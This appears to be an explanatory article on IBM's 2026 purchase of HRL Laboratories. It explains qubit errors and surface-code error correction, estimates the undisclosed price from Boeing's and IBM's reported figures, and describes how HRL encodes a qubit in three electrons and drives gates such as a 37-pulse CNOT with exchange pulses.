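# IBM's acquisition of HRL Laboratories and its silicon spin qubits

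## What a quantum computer needs from its qubits

On 23 July 2026 IBM signed an agreement to buy HRL Laboratories, a research company in Malibu, California, owned jointly by Boeing and General Motors. The purchase closed on 26 August at an undisclosed price. IBM builds its quantum computers from superconducting circuits, which conduct electricity without resistance, whereas HRL works with the spins of single electrons in silicon. When it announced the agreement, IBM (2026) said its main reason was that HRL's knowledge of spin qubits could offer new insights into building larger machines in the next decade. When the purchase closed, IBM (2026) also cited HRL's work on cryogenics, control electronics and packaging. In a Reuters interview reported by Quartz (2026), Jay Gambetta, IBM's director of research, said that spin qubits are much smaller than superconducting ones and that their size will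 start to matter to IBM after Blue Jay, a superconducting machine it plans for the 2030s.

Qubit size matters so much to IBM, even though it already has working quantum computers, because qubits fail often and it takes many of them to make up for the failures.

### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems with two states that can also be in a combination of both, called a superposition. Physicists write such a state as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it leaves the qubit in the measured state, so the original amplitudes are lost. The signs of the amplitudes do not affect these probabilities, but they can affect the result if further operations come before the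 measurement, because amplitudes can then add up or cancel.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and every additional qubit doubles the number. Qubits are entangled when they can be described only as a group. Scientific American's *An illustrated field guide to qubits* compares a quantum computer to a machine that explores all the routes through a maze at once. But the final measurement extracts only a little information about the computations those routes represent, as the Google researcher Stephen Jordan points out in *Quantum Computing Explained*, an introduction by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A useful algorithm therefore has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers largely cancel, which happens only if the amplitudes stay accurate until the end.

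Quantum programs consist of gates, which are operations on one or more qubits. A one-qubit gate works like a rotation of a globe on which 0 is the north pole, 1 is the south pole and every other point is a superposition. A two-qubit gate can change one qubit in a way that depends on the state of the other. The standard example, the CNOT, flips the second qubit if the first is in state 1. If the first is in an equal superposition and the second is in state 0, the CNOT produces an equal superposition of 00 and 11, so measuring either qubit also determines the state of the other. One-qubit gates and CNOTs together are enough for any quantum computation.

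Gates fail partly because they are analogue operations. Suppose a gate should turn a qubit by 180 degrees, from 0 to 1, but the control pulse overshoots by 1%. A measurement straight afterwards would give the wrong answer about once in 4,000 times. Ten such gates in a row overshoot by ten times the angle, and because the probability of error grows with the square of the angle, the measurement would then be wrong about once in 40 times.

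Outside disturbances can also ruin a superposition, and NIST lists stray electric and magnetic fields, temperature fluctuations and cosmic rays among them. Qubits also lose their states with time. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Quantum in the Palm of Your Hand* (2026) reports that Princeton scientists have made superconducting qubits that last more than a millisecond, nearly fifteen times longer than those in industry-standard processors. That puts the industry standard at about 70 microseconds. If a gate takes 70 nanoseconds, a qubit with that lifetime has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of decaying during the gate, however good the control pulse is. Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) explains that researchers need qubits that are isolated from disturbances yet easy to manipulate. These needs conflict because a wire that brings in a control signal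 can also bring in noise.

In March 2025 NIST put the error rate of the best quantum computers at roughly one in every thousand operations, compared with about one in a quintillion (10¹⁸) for classical computers. If each gate fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing N gates without any error is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 gates, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is tolerable because the program can be run several times. For 10,000 gates it is about 1 in 22,000. For 100 million gates, the number IBM intends its planned Starling machine to run, it is less than 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰.

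The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal, and some errors leave the answer unchanged. But allowing for that makes little difference with a number this size. To get through 100 million gates with a probability of 99%, a machine would need an error rate of about 1 in 10 billion per gate, ten million times lower than NIST's figure. Better hardware alone is unlikely to close that gap, so designers rely on redundancy.

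### From physical to logical qubits

Engineers can protect an ordinary bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability p, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001 that is about 3 in a million, and with five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. Redundancy helps only while p is below one half. Above that value, the majority is wrong more often than a single bit, and adding copies increases the error rate further.

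Qubits cannot be protected by copying and voting in the same way, because no operation can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring the qubits to take a vote would destroy the superposition. They are also subject to two kinds of error, bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of β. Quantum error-correcting codes avoid copying by spreading the amplitudes of one qubit over several entangled ones. The simplest code turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. Helper qubits then measure whether qubits one and two agree, and whether qubits two and three agree. If only the first pair disagrees, qubit one has flipped; if only the second pair disagrees, qubit three has flipped; if both disagree, qubit two has flipped. These results contain no information about α or β, so the superposition survives. The checks also handle small over-rotations, because measuring the agreement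 forces the qubit either back to its proper state or into a complete flip, which the control system can undo.

This code does not detect phase flips, because α|000⟩ − β|111⟩ passes both checks. A full quantum code needs a second set of checks to detect them. The surface code, a common choice for superconducting chips, performs both sets on a square grid where qubits interact only with their nearest neighbours.

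*CUDA-Q Logical* (2026), a paper on software for such codes, defines a physical qubit as a piece of hardware subject to noise and a logical qubit as information that a code protects. It defines the code distance, d, as the smallest number of physical errors that can change this information without being detected. A code of distance d detects up to d − 1 errors and corrects up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. A distance-2 code can therefore detect one error but not correct it, while distance 3 corrects one error and distance 5 corrects two. In its usual compact layout, a surface code uses d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, for a total of 17 at distance 3 and 49 at distance 5.

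The extra qubits can fail too, and so can the gates that carry out the checks, so a larger code helps only if the physical error rate is below a value called the error threshold. This is far lower than the 50% threshold for a majority vote. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025), a course text, puts it between 0.1% and 1% for the surface code. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) found a threshold of about 0.7 to 0.8% in simulations of code distances 3 to 17.

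The further the physical error rate is below the threshold, the more each increase in distance lowers the logical error rate. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) gives the logical error rate as p_L = AΛ^(−d/2), where A is a constant and Λ (lambda) is the factor by which the logical error rate falls when the distance d increases by two. As a rough rule, Λ is the threshold divided by the physical error rate, so a threshold of 0.75% and a physical error rate of 0.5% give Λ = 1.5. This agrees well with the simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack*, where increasing the distance from 3 to 17, or seven steps of two, lowered the logical error rate about fifteenfold, a factor of 1.47 per step. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the same rule gives Λ = 7.5, and seven steps would lower the logical error rate more than a millionfold.

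Suppose a distance-3 surface code fails twice in 1,000 rounds of checks, and each increase of 2 in distance cuts the failure rate by a factor of 7.5. Nine increases bring the rate below 1 in 10 billion, at distance 21, where each logical qubit takes 881 physical qubits. A thousand logical qubits would need close to a million physical qubits. Denser codes can reduce that number considerably. *Tour de gross* (Yoder, Schoute and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM design with a distance-12 code that holds 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, but requires connections between qubits that are far apart on the chip. Quanta Magazine reports estimates that a useful machine would need at least tens of thousands of qubits and perhaps millions.

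Protecting stored information is also easier than computing with it. If a CNOT's first qubit has wrongly flipped to 1, the gate flips the second qubit as well, so errors can spread through the circuits meant to catch them. Fault tolerance, the ability to run long computations reliably even though every physical part sometimes fails, requires circuits in which a single fault cannot grow into more errors than the code can correct. Yoder and colleagues estimate that, with physical errors of 1 in 1,000, their distance-12 code fails about 1.6 times in a billion idle steps, but a joint measurement on two separate blocks of the code fails about once in 500 attempts, which is worse than the bare hardware. With physical errors of 1 in 10,000, the joint measurement fails about once in 20 million attempts, so a tenfold improvement in the qubits makes it some 40,000 times more reliable.

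The threshold theorem gives a theoretical reason for optimism. If the error rate of every component is below a critical value, a computation can be arbitrarily long. One proof nests error-correcting codes inside one another. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%, one level of encoding reduces the error rate to about 1 in 10,000, two levels to 1 in a million and three to 1 in 10 billion. Each level multiplies the size of the circuit by no more than a fixed factor.

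Real chips are less uniform than the theorem's components. On an IBM processor named ibm_phoenix, the average component should be good enough for larger codes to help, but *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) found that a few poor qubits severely limited the gain. One remedy is to work around bad components. In *Error correction on an array of superconducting qubits with defective components* (2026), a distance-5 code on a 120-qubit IBM chip had a logical error rate of 4.49% per round with a standard circuit and 1.62% with one that avoided the defects. Even with the better circuit, the distance-5 code beat the best distance-3 code for only one type of stored state, and only after the experimenters discarded runs in which a qubit had probably left its two working states. Results improve when experimenters can choose which region of the chip to use. *Demonstration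 of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that on selected patches of an IBM processor, a larger distance lowered the error rate for both types of stored state.

It is not yet known whether such gains continue at the distances that a useful machine needs. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) objects that experimenters have measured Λ only at distances 3 through 7, and that projections to distance 30 assume it will stay constant. The objection seems fair, because the theorem depends on assumptions about noise, and errors that strike many qubits at once could violate those assumptions without showing up clearly in a small code. This is a reason to build and measure larger codes, but it is not evidence that they will fail.

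### Superconducting and spin qubits compared

Any type of qubit therefore has to meet two conflicting requirements, a low error rate and very large numbers. IBM's *What are spin qubits?*, published when the company announced the agreement, emphasizes what its old and new technologies have in common: both sit on chips made with ordinary fabrication tools, need refrigeration, and respond to external signals. The table's values for spin qubits come largely from *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (2026), in which the HRL Quantum Team and collaborators describe their latest processor.

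| | Superconducting qubit | Spin qubit | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stores the information | The energy level of a small circuit | The spin of one or more electrons in quantum dots, tiny regions where voltages trap single electrons; HRL uses three electrons per qubit | Scientific American; IBM |
| Typical size | Visible to the naked eye: an early-2010s chip, 6 millimetres on a side, held four | Far below a micrometre per dot: the finest electrode pattern on HRL's chip repeats every 70 nanometres | Quanta Magazine; HRL Quantum Team |
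| Operating temperature | About 0.015 kelvin | Up to about 1 kelvin; electrons in HRL's processor averaged 0.15 kelvin | IBM; HRL Quantum Team |
| How gates are applied | Microwave pulses | In HRL's design, voltage pulses that push neighbouring electrons closer together or further apart | Quanta Magazine; IBM |
| How chips are made | Thin layers of metals such as aluminium and niobium on silicon wafers | Electrodes on layers of silicon and silicon-germanium; HRL uses 200-millimetre wafers | Quanta Magazine; HRL Quantum Team |

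A refrigerator can remove far more heat at 1 kelvin than at 0.015 kelvin, so warmer qubits would allow more electronics nearby. IBM says spin qubits can tolerate 1 kelvin, but HRL obtained its results at a much lower temperature, in the same type of refrigerator that superconducting qubits use.

The size advantage of spin qubits is harder to dispute. If a superconducting qubit with its couplers and readout circuits takes up one square millimetre, a million of them would cover a square metre, the area of about fourteen 300-millimetre wafers, and IBM would have to link many chips into one machine. A million spin qubits would fit on ten square millimetres if each took up ten square micrometres, including its electrodes. However, fitting the dots on a chip is easier than wiring them, because each dot needs its own electrodes and every electrode needs a connection to something that controls it.

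## HRL, its owners and the terms of the sale

Boeing and General Motors came to own HRL Laboratories, which builds quantum processors, because each had bought all or part of Hughes Aircraft, the company that founded the laboratory.

### From Hughes Aircraft to IBM

Howard Hughes's aircraft company turned to electronics after the Second World War, and in 1948 it set up the Hughes Research and Development Laboratories in Culver City, California. The first projects included microwave transmitters and radar displays, according to IBM Research's *A brief history of HRL Laboratories*. The laboratory opened its Malibu site in 1960, and that year Theodore Maiman, Irnee D'Haenens and Charles Asawa built the first laser, ahead of several competing groups.

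Robert Bower's work in 1965 was closer to what HRL does now. He improved the manufacture of silicon transistors with the self-aligned gate, in which a transistor's control electrode also serves as the stencil for the regions on either side of it. IBM Research says all of today's integrated circuits rely on this technique. The laboratory also began studying ion engines in the early 1960s, and its prototype contributed to one that flew on a satellite in 1997.

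General Motors bought Hughes Aircraft in 1985, after bidding about $5 billion. In 1997 it sold the Hughes defence business to Raytheon and turned Hughes's research laboratory into a separate company, HRL Laboratories, which GM and Raytheon co-owned. Boeing became a third owner in 2000, when it bought the Hughes satellite business from GM. Raytheon decided to sell its stake in 2007, which left Boeing and GM as the owners. GM kept its share for another 19 years, although it had already sold the defence and satellite businesses that the laboratory originally served.

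HRL developed its spin qubits during this period. In January 2012 its physicists reported in *Nature* that they had made a pair of electrons in silicon oscillate between two spin states, an early step towards the processor that attracted IBM. The company earned its money from its owners, US government contracts and other commercial customers. It has obtained more than 1,100 patents, 69 of them in 2024, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *IBM purchases HRL Labs for undisclosed amount* (2026).

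Besides its Malibu headquarters, HRL has a 60,000-square-foot plant in Camarillo, in neighbouring Ventura County. It moved into the plant in May 2025 and employed about 60 people there at the time, Pacific Coast Business Times reports. They mainly make light-sensitive chips for infrared cameras used in space, so their number is a poor guide to the size of the quantum team. IBM did not disclose HRL's total staff or income when it announced the purchase.

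### The agreement and the closing

On 23 July 2026, IBM signed a definitive agreement, a binding contract that fixes the price and terms of a sale but does not yet transfer the company. The transfer depended on regulatory approvals and what IBM called customary closing conditions. These usually require that no court has blocked the sale, that the seller's statements about the business are still true and that nothing has seriously damaged the business in the meantime. IBM expected to complete the purchase by 30 September, the end of the third quarter.

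HRL said in its notice of the sale to IBM that the agreement started the regulatory review. Neither company named the authorities involved, but US antitrust law requires companies to report acquisitions above a certain size, about $134 million in 2026, to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then normally wait 30 days. The purchase of HRL was almost certainly large enough, because Boeing's profit on its share alone exceeded that amount. Because IBM is an American company, the sale did not need the separate US government review for foreign buyers of sensitive businesses.

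IBM announced on 26 August that it had completed the purchase, 34 days after signing and five weeks before its deadline. AirPro News' *Boeing and GM Complete Sale of HRL Laboratories to IBM* (2026) dates the completion to 25 August. Both can be right, because IBM did not say which day the sale closed. Either way, the interval is just long enough for a 30-day waiting period. An in-depth antitrust investigation usually takes many months, so the authorities probably did not open one.

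Boeing and GM will continue to work with IBM and HRL on quantum applications and what IBM calls advanced technology development. IBM has announced no details of this partnership, including how long it will last, who will pay for the work, or whether the former owners may still use HRL's existing inventions. Access to those inventions could matter a good deal to Boeing and GM, since they had supported the laboratory's research for at least 26 years.

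### What IBM probably paid

IBM did not disclose the price, but the companies' results for the third quarter make a rough estimate possible.

Pham's *Boeing (BA) Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), citing the company's earnings release, reports that Boeing made a gain of $252 million on the sale. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Boeing Q3 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. A gain is what the seller receives minus the asset's book value and any costs of the sale, so $252 million is a reasonable minimum for Boeing's part of the price. If Boeing's books valued its share of HRL at $100 million, for example, Boeing received about $352 million.

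The price of the whole company depends on how much of it Boeing owned, which none of the parties stated when they announced the sale. If Boeing owned a fraction *f* of HRL, its books valued that share at *B* million dollars, and IBM paid the two owners in proportion to their shares, then

price = (252 + *B*) / *f* million dollars.

With equal shares and a book value of zero, the price comes to $504 million. A higher book value or a smaller share for Boeing would raise it.

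IBM's accounts suggest that it paid at most $0.97 billion for HRL. IBM's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows that it spent $10.48 billion on acquisitions in the first half of the year, after subtracting the cash held by the businesses it bought. In its third-quarter results, IBM (2026) put the total for the first nine months at $11.4 billion. The difference is $0.92 billion, or up to $0.97 billion if IBM rounded the larger figure down. This covers every acquisition IBM paid for between July and September, including HRL.

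The table combines the two limits. Its last column gives the highest book value that Boeing's share could have had if IBM had spent the full $970 million on HRL.

| Boeing's assumed share of HRL | Minimum price of HRL | Maximum book value of Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $756 million | $71 million |
| One half | $504 million | $233 million |
| Two thirds | $378 million | $395 million |

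If HRL's two owners held equal shares, which is a natural guess, the price was between about $0.5 billion and just under $1 billion. If Boeing's share were below 26%, the minimum price would exceed the maximum, so Boeing probably owned more than a quarter of HRL.

The minimum price is more certain than the maximum. IBM's spending figure excludes any payments it may have promised for later years. It also subtracts acquired cash, so the headline price would have been higher if HRL held a lot of cash. However, IBM may have bought other businesses in the same quarter, in which case less of the total was for HRL.

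Boeing's cash balance offers a weak check. Boeing reported that its cash and marketable securities rose from $20.0 billion to $20.7 billion during the quarter, while its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on plant and equipment) was $464 million. Allowing for rounding, free cash flow leaves between $140 million and $340 million of the increase unexplained. Money from the HRL sale would not count towards free cash flow, so a receipt of a few hundred million dollars would be consistent with this gap, although dividends and other payments also affect the balance.

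GM's results add less information. General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026) reports net income of $3.3 billion for the quarter. A gain as large as Boeing's would be less than 8% of that, even before tax, so GM had less reason than Boeing to draw attention to it.

### Why Boeing and GM sold

In HRL's announcement of the agreement, the sellers gave no reason for the sale and only celebrated the achievements of the laboratory's employees. AirPro News describes the sale as supporting Boeing's return to its core aerospace business. That is plausible given Boeing's results, though they also suggest that Boeing did not sell mainly to raise cash.

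Boeing reported a net loss of $551 million for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of almost $6 billion in the same period of 2025. It owed $45.9 billion, and its spending on plant and equipment had risen by half in a year, to $3 billion. Selling HRL would have done little for Boeing's solvency, because the gain equals only about 0.5% of that debt and Boeing also had $10 billion of unused credit. The sale did free managers from overseeing a company whose quantum work was unlikely to help Boeing build aircraft for many years.

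The sale had a much larger effect on Boeing's reported profit. The gain made up 71% of Boeing's operating profit of $354 million for the quarter, and Pham calculates that the profit would otherwise have been about $102 million, or 0.4% of revenue. Boeing's "core" operating profit, which leaves out certain pension effects, was $204 million and would have been a loss of $48 million without the gain. Boeing recorded the gain in its defence and space division, where it accounted for just over half of the operating profit of $492 million. There is no sign that Boeing sold HRL to improve one quarter's results, though it may have welcomed the timing.

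GM had even less need of the money. On the day it published its third-quarter results, it announced that its board had authorised another $20 billion of share buybacks. GM's half of the highest likely price for HRL would be less than 3% of that sum.

Both owners more likely sold because spin qubits had reached a stage that required a different kind of owner. Large machines based on them are at least a decade away on IBM's schedule, and developing them requires chip production and quantum engineering on a scale that neither an aircraft maker nor a carmaker has. The continuing partnership may give Boeing and GM access to the results while IBM pays most of the cost. This is an inference from the companies' businesses, but Rob Vasquez, HRL's president and chief executive, said something similar about the laboratory in IBM's announcement. He called the sale "the natural next chapter" and said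 that HRL looked forward to working with IBM's staff on "fundamental infrastructure".

### IBM's finances around the deal

On 14 July, nine days before the agreement was signed, IBM's shares fell by more than 25% after it published weak preliminary results for the second quarter. Revenue grew by 9% from a year earlier in the first quarter but by only 1% in the second, to $17.2 billion, according to figures in IBM's quarterly report. Second-quarter revenue from sales, as distinct from services and financing, fell slightly.

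Neither IBM nor HRL mentioned the fall in the share price when they announced the purchase, and the two events are probably unrelated. Examining a business and negotiating its purchase usually takes months, particularly when the business works for the US government, so the talks had almost certainly begun before 14 July. At most, the fall could have given IBM a reason to delay or withdraw, but IBM did not do so.

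IBM could easily afford HRL, even though it had already spent heavily on other companies. On 22 July IBM (2026) reported $8.2 billion in cash and marketable securities, down from $14.5 billion at the end of 2025, and debt of $62.0 billion. In the third quarter it generated $3.0 billion of free cash flow and paid $1.6 billion in dividends. The remaining $1.4 billion exceeded the highest likely price of HRL. That price would equal less than six weeks of IBM's research and development spending at the second-quarter rate of $2.3 billion a quarter.

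On 21 October, after the purchase, IBM reported that third-quarter revenue had grown by 5%, and it raised its forecast for the year's free cash flow. Its cash and marketable securities had recovered to $11.1 billion by the end of September, but its debt had also grown, to $63.8 billion.

### HRL under IBM

HRL is now a subsidiary of IBM but has kept its name, its headquarters in Malibu, and Vasquez as president and chief executive. IBM announced no job cuts, closures or new managers when it completed the purchase, though buyers often make such changes only months later. IBM's results, published eight weeks after the closing, did not list HRL as a separate business, so its revenue and costs are still not public.

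HRL also intends to keep working for outside customers. When IBM announced the agreement, Vasquez spoke of combining the two companies' research for both commercial and government clients. The money HRL used to receive from Boeing and GM is less certain. If they now pay only for particular joint projects, IBM will have to finance the rest of the research they once supported, in addition to paying the purchase price.

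## How HRL stores a qubit in three electrons

An electron's spin has two states, so a single electron in silicon can serve as a qubit, and many laboratories build spin qubits this way. HRL uses three electrons per qubit instead. This requires more quantum dots and longer gates, but HRL can run a whole computation with voltage pulses between neighbouring electrons, without the microwaves and magnetic fields that single-electron qubits need. The scheme comes from theory papers published in 2000, including one with David DiVincenzo, then at IBM, as lead author.

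### Spin and the exchange interaction

Spin is an intrinsic angular momentum that makes every electron a tiny magnet. Electrons have spin ½, in units of Planck's constant divided by 2π. Measuring the spin along any direction gives either up (↑) or down (↓), but before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition of the two.

HRL holds each electron in a quantum dot. *Universal logic with encoded spin qubits in silicon* (Weinstein, Reed and colleagues, 2022) describes an HRL device in which the electrons sit in a 5-nanometre layer of silicon between layers of silicon-germanium. The silicon-germanium stops the electrons from moving up or down, and voltages on electrodes above the layers stop them from moving sideways. One electrode over each dot holds its electron in place, and another between each pair of dots sets the height of the barrier between them.

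Two neighbouring electrons can combine their spins in four ways. In the singlet the spins cancel, and the total spin is 0:

S = (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

The other three combinations, the triplets, have a total spin of 1. They are ↑↑, ↓↓ and T₀ = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2. Swapping the two spins reverses the sign of the singlet and leaves the triplets unchanged.

When a voltage pulse lowers the barrier, the regions the two electrons occupy begin to overlap. The Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state, keeps the electrons of a triplet apart, while those of a singlet can share the same space. Together with the electrical repulsion between the electrons, this makes the singlet's energy lower than the triplets' by an amount J. Physicists call this the exchange interaction.

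The phase of a quantum state changes at a rate proportional to its energy, so during the pulse the singlet gets out of step with the triplets. This is enough to move spins around. The state ↑↓ is an equal superposition of T₀ and S, and ↓↑ is the same superposition with the sign of S reversed. Once the singlet is half a cycle out of step, ↑↓ has become ↓↑, and the electrons have swapped spins. A shorter pulse swaps them partly, for which *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* gives the formula

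U(θ) = cos θ + i sin θ · SWAP

A pulse with θ = 0 does nothing, θ = π/4 is half a swap, and θ = π/2 is a full swap, apart from an overall phase that has no effect. Elsewhere the same paper labels pulses by the phase difference between singlet and triplet, which is 2θ, so a full swap appears there as U(π). Below, θ has the same meaning as in the formula.

If J stays constant for a time t, the size of θ is πJt/h, where h is Planck's constant. At J/h = 100 megahertz, a full swap takes 5 nanoseconds. If J varies during the pulse, θ depends only on the integral of J over time, not on the exact shape of the pulse. The interaction also switches off well. In the 2022 device, J/h was below 10 kilohertz between pulses, and a change of about 100 millivolts raised it to megahertz or gigahertz.

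### Why one electron is not enough

Exchange pulses alone cannot run a computer that has one electron per qubit. Swapping spins changes neither the total spin of a group of electrons nor the number of spins that point up. If ↑ stands for 0, two qubits in the state 00 are ↑↑, and no sequence of swaps can turn them into 01. Designers of single-electron qubits therefore also need a way to rotate individual spins, usually microwaves in a magnetic field.

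In the 2000 paper *Universal Quantum Computation with the Exchange Interaction*, DiVincenzo, Bacon and colleagues got round this by choosing states for 0 and 1 that have the same total spin and the same number of up spins, so that exchange can turn one into the other. The paper lists DiVincenzo's address as IBM's Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Bacon, Kempe and others had already proved that exchange is sufficient for suitably encoded qubits, but they had not shown whether a practical gate would take ten pulses or 10,000. The 2000 paper gave explicit sequences short enough to try in a laboratory.

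Two electrons per qubit would not do. An exchange pulse changes the phase between S and T₀, but it cannot turn one into the other. Three electrons are the smallest number that works. Their spins can add up to ½ or to 3/2, and together they have eight states:

| Total spin of all three | First two electrons | Number of states | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Singlet | 2 | 0 |
| ½ | Triplet | 2 | 1 |
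| 3/2 | Triplet | 4 | Leaked |

There are two versions of 0 and two of 1 because a total spin of ½ can point up or down. HRL leaves this overall direction random because it carries no information and exchange pulses within the qubit do not depend on it. A magnetic field that is uniform across the three dots affects only this direction, so it does not disturb the qubit.

For an overall spin pointing up, the two states are

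|0⟩ = (|↑↓↑⟩ − |↓↑↑⟩)/√2

|1⟩ = (2|↑↑↓⟩ − |↑↓↑⟩ − |↓↑↑⟩)/√6

In |0⟩, the first two electrons form a singlet and the third points up. In |1⟩, the first two are in a mixture of triplets, combined with the third so that the total spin is still ½. The third electron mainly serves to give the second another neighbour with which to exchange spin, though IBM describes it as keeping the system in check.

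HRL also uses the difference between singlet and triplet to read the qubit. The control system sets the voltages so that the first two electrons would have less energy if they shared one dot. A singlet pair can share a dot, but the exclusion principle prevents a triplet pair from doing so. A charge sensor next to the dots detects whether an electron has moved. HRL prepares a 0 similarly, by letting the first two electrons settle into a singlet, and the third electron needs no preparation.

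### Reaching every one-qubit gate

The effect of a swap on the encoded qubit follows from the two states above. Swapping electrons 1 and 2 reverses the sign of |0⟩, which contains their singlet, and does nothing to |1⟩. Swapping electrons 2 and 3 in |0⟩ gives (|↑↑↓⟩ − |↓↑↑⟩)/√2, which equals ½|0⟩ + (√3/2)|1⟩. Doing the same for |1⟩ completes the second matrix. In the basis (0, 1):

SWAP₁₂ = [[−1, 0], [0, 1]]

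SWAP₂₃ = ½ [[1, √3], [√3, −1]]

A full swap of electrons 2 and 3 therefore turns 0 into a state that is measured as 1 with probability (√3/2)² = 3/4. A partial swap gives ¾ sin²θ, so a single pulse can't raise the probability above 3/4. In *Quantifying error and leakage in an encoded Si/SiGe triple-dot qubit*, Andrews, Jones and colleagues (2018) used this oscillation to calibrate an HRL device. They prepared a 0, applied pulses of increasing strength to electrons 2 and 3, and used the rise and fall of the readings to work out how far each voltage turned the qubit.

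"Turned" is meant literally on the globe of one-qubit states, where 0 is the north pole. Both matrices have the form

−[[cos α, sin α], [sin α, −cos α]]

where α is the angle between the north pole and the axis about which the pulse turns the globe. For SWAP₁₂, α is 0, so pulses on electrons 1 and 2 turn the globe about its polar axis. For SWAP₂₃, cos α is −½, so pulses on electrons 2 and 3 turn it about an axis 120° away. In both cases the angle of rotation is 2θ.

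Rotations about two different axes can produce any one-qubit gate, and four pulses are always enough. A qubit in state 0 starts at the north pole. A pulse on electrons 2 and 3 can move it to any latitude down to 30° south, where the probability of reading 1 is 3/4. A pulse on electrons 1 and 2 can then move it to any longitude. Every circle about the tilted axis passes through the region that these two pulses cover, so a third pulse, again on electrons 2 and 3, can move the state to any point on the globe.

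A gate must also turn the rest of the globe around that point by the right amount. An extra pulse on electrons 1 and 2 at the start does this, because it leaves the north pole in place. This makes four pulses, the number DiVincenzo and colleagues had found by numerical search. They also found that three are enough if electrons 1 and 3 can exchange directly.

Many gates need fewer than four pulses. The Hadamard gate, which turns 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, takes three. Andrews and colleagues give them as rotations of 0.96 radians about the polar axis, 4.37 about the tilted axis and 0.96 about the polar axis again. The middle pulse has θ = 2.185, which makes ¾ sin²θ one half, as an equal superposition requires. They needed an average of 2.7 pulses per gate for the Clifford group, a standard set of 24 one-qubit gates, compared with 1.9 for qubits whose two axes are perpendicular.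 HRL's 2026 processor uses four pulses for each one-qubit gate.

### Why a CNOT takes 37 pulses

A CNOT acts on two qubits and therefore on six electrons. To entangle the qubits, some pulses have to act between an electron in one qubit and an electron in the other. Such a pulse preserves the total spin of all six electrons but not that of each group of three, so it moves both qubits partly out of the states that encode 0 and 1. The rest of the sequence has to bring the qubits exactly back into those encoding states, with the CNOT applied.

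DiVincenzo and colleagues found a sequence of 19 pulses that, with a few added one-qubit gates, produces a CNOT. It works only if the overall spin of both qubits points the same way, which requires a magnetic field during preparation. Otherwise, the six electrons can have a total spin of either 0 or 1, and the same pulses must produce a CNOT in both cases. The group tried sequences of up to 36 pulses, applied one at a time, and found none that worked for both.

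Bryan Fong, who worked at HRL, and Wandzura solved the problem in *Universal Quantum Computation and Leakage Reduction in the 3-Qubit Decoherence Free Subsystem* (2011). They used a genetic algorithm, a program that randomly changes a population of pulse sequences and keeps the most successful. It found an exact CNOT that works whichever way the overall spins point. The sequence has 22 pulses and takes 13 time steps, because some pulses are simultaneous. The best previous solution needed about 50 pulses.

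Zeuch and Bonesteel explained in 2016 why the genetic algorithm's sequence works, and Weinstein and colleagues summarise their analysis. The state of one qubit, the control, determines whether the other, the target, flips. The sequence repeats one building block three times, and the block acts on the control and one electron of the target. If the control is 0, the block does nothing, but if it is 1, the block swaps the control's overall spin direction with that electron's spin.

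With the target's electrons numbered 4, 5 and 6, the CNOT applies the block to electron 4, then to 5, then to 4 again. If the control is 1, the three exchanges swap electrons 4 and 5 and restore the control's overall direction. Electrons 4 and 5 are the pair that encodes the target, so swapping them reverses the sign of the target's 0 and leaves its 1 unchanged. The sign change therefore depends on both qubits. A Hadamard gate on the target before and after this sequence converts the sign change into a flip, and a small correction to the control completes the CNOT.

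In HRL's 2022 device this took 28 pulses. The three blocks contain 12 half swaps, and the correction adds two more. Another 12 full swaps bring the right electrons next to each other, because the six dots formed a line and each electron could exchange only with its neighbours. After simplification, the Hadamard gates add two pulses. The total is higher than Fong and Wandzura's 22 partly because the device read each qubit through the two electrons at its outer end of the line, whereas their sequence places the encoding pairs in the middle.

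The 2026 processor uses 37 pulses in 45 time steps, because HRL gave up some speed for regularity. Pulses on each pair of electrons now come at even intervals, and no electron takes part in two consecutive pulses. The designers achieved this by rearranging the sequence, inserting pairs of full swaps that cancel each other, and leaving at least eight steps empty.

The regular rhythm reduces how much each voltage pulse disturbs the next, and the additional swaps average out some of the magnetic noise. In HRL's simulations, disturbances in the wiring caused almost five times as much error as the chip's own noise when pulses were 8 nanoseconds apart, but just over a tenth as much when they were 20 nanoseconds apart. HRL chose 20 nanoseconds, so 45 steps take about 0.9 microseconds.

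### How a qubit leaks, and how HRL resets it

Exchange pulses within a qubit cannot change its total spin from ½ to 3/2, but magnetic fields can if they differ from dot to dot. Silicon-29 and germanium-73 nuclei in the chip are small magnets that fluctuate at random, so HRL uses material with few of them. Superconducting metal on the chip also distorts any magnetic field, so HRL cancels the Earth's field for its 2026 processor with coils outside the refrigerator. But in the 2022 device, whose electrodes were at most weakly superconducting, Weinstein and colleagues found that a weak applied field suppressed part of the nuclear noise and nearly halved the error of two-qubit gates. The error rose again above about 3 millitesla.

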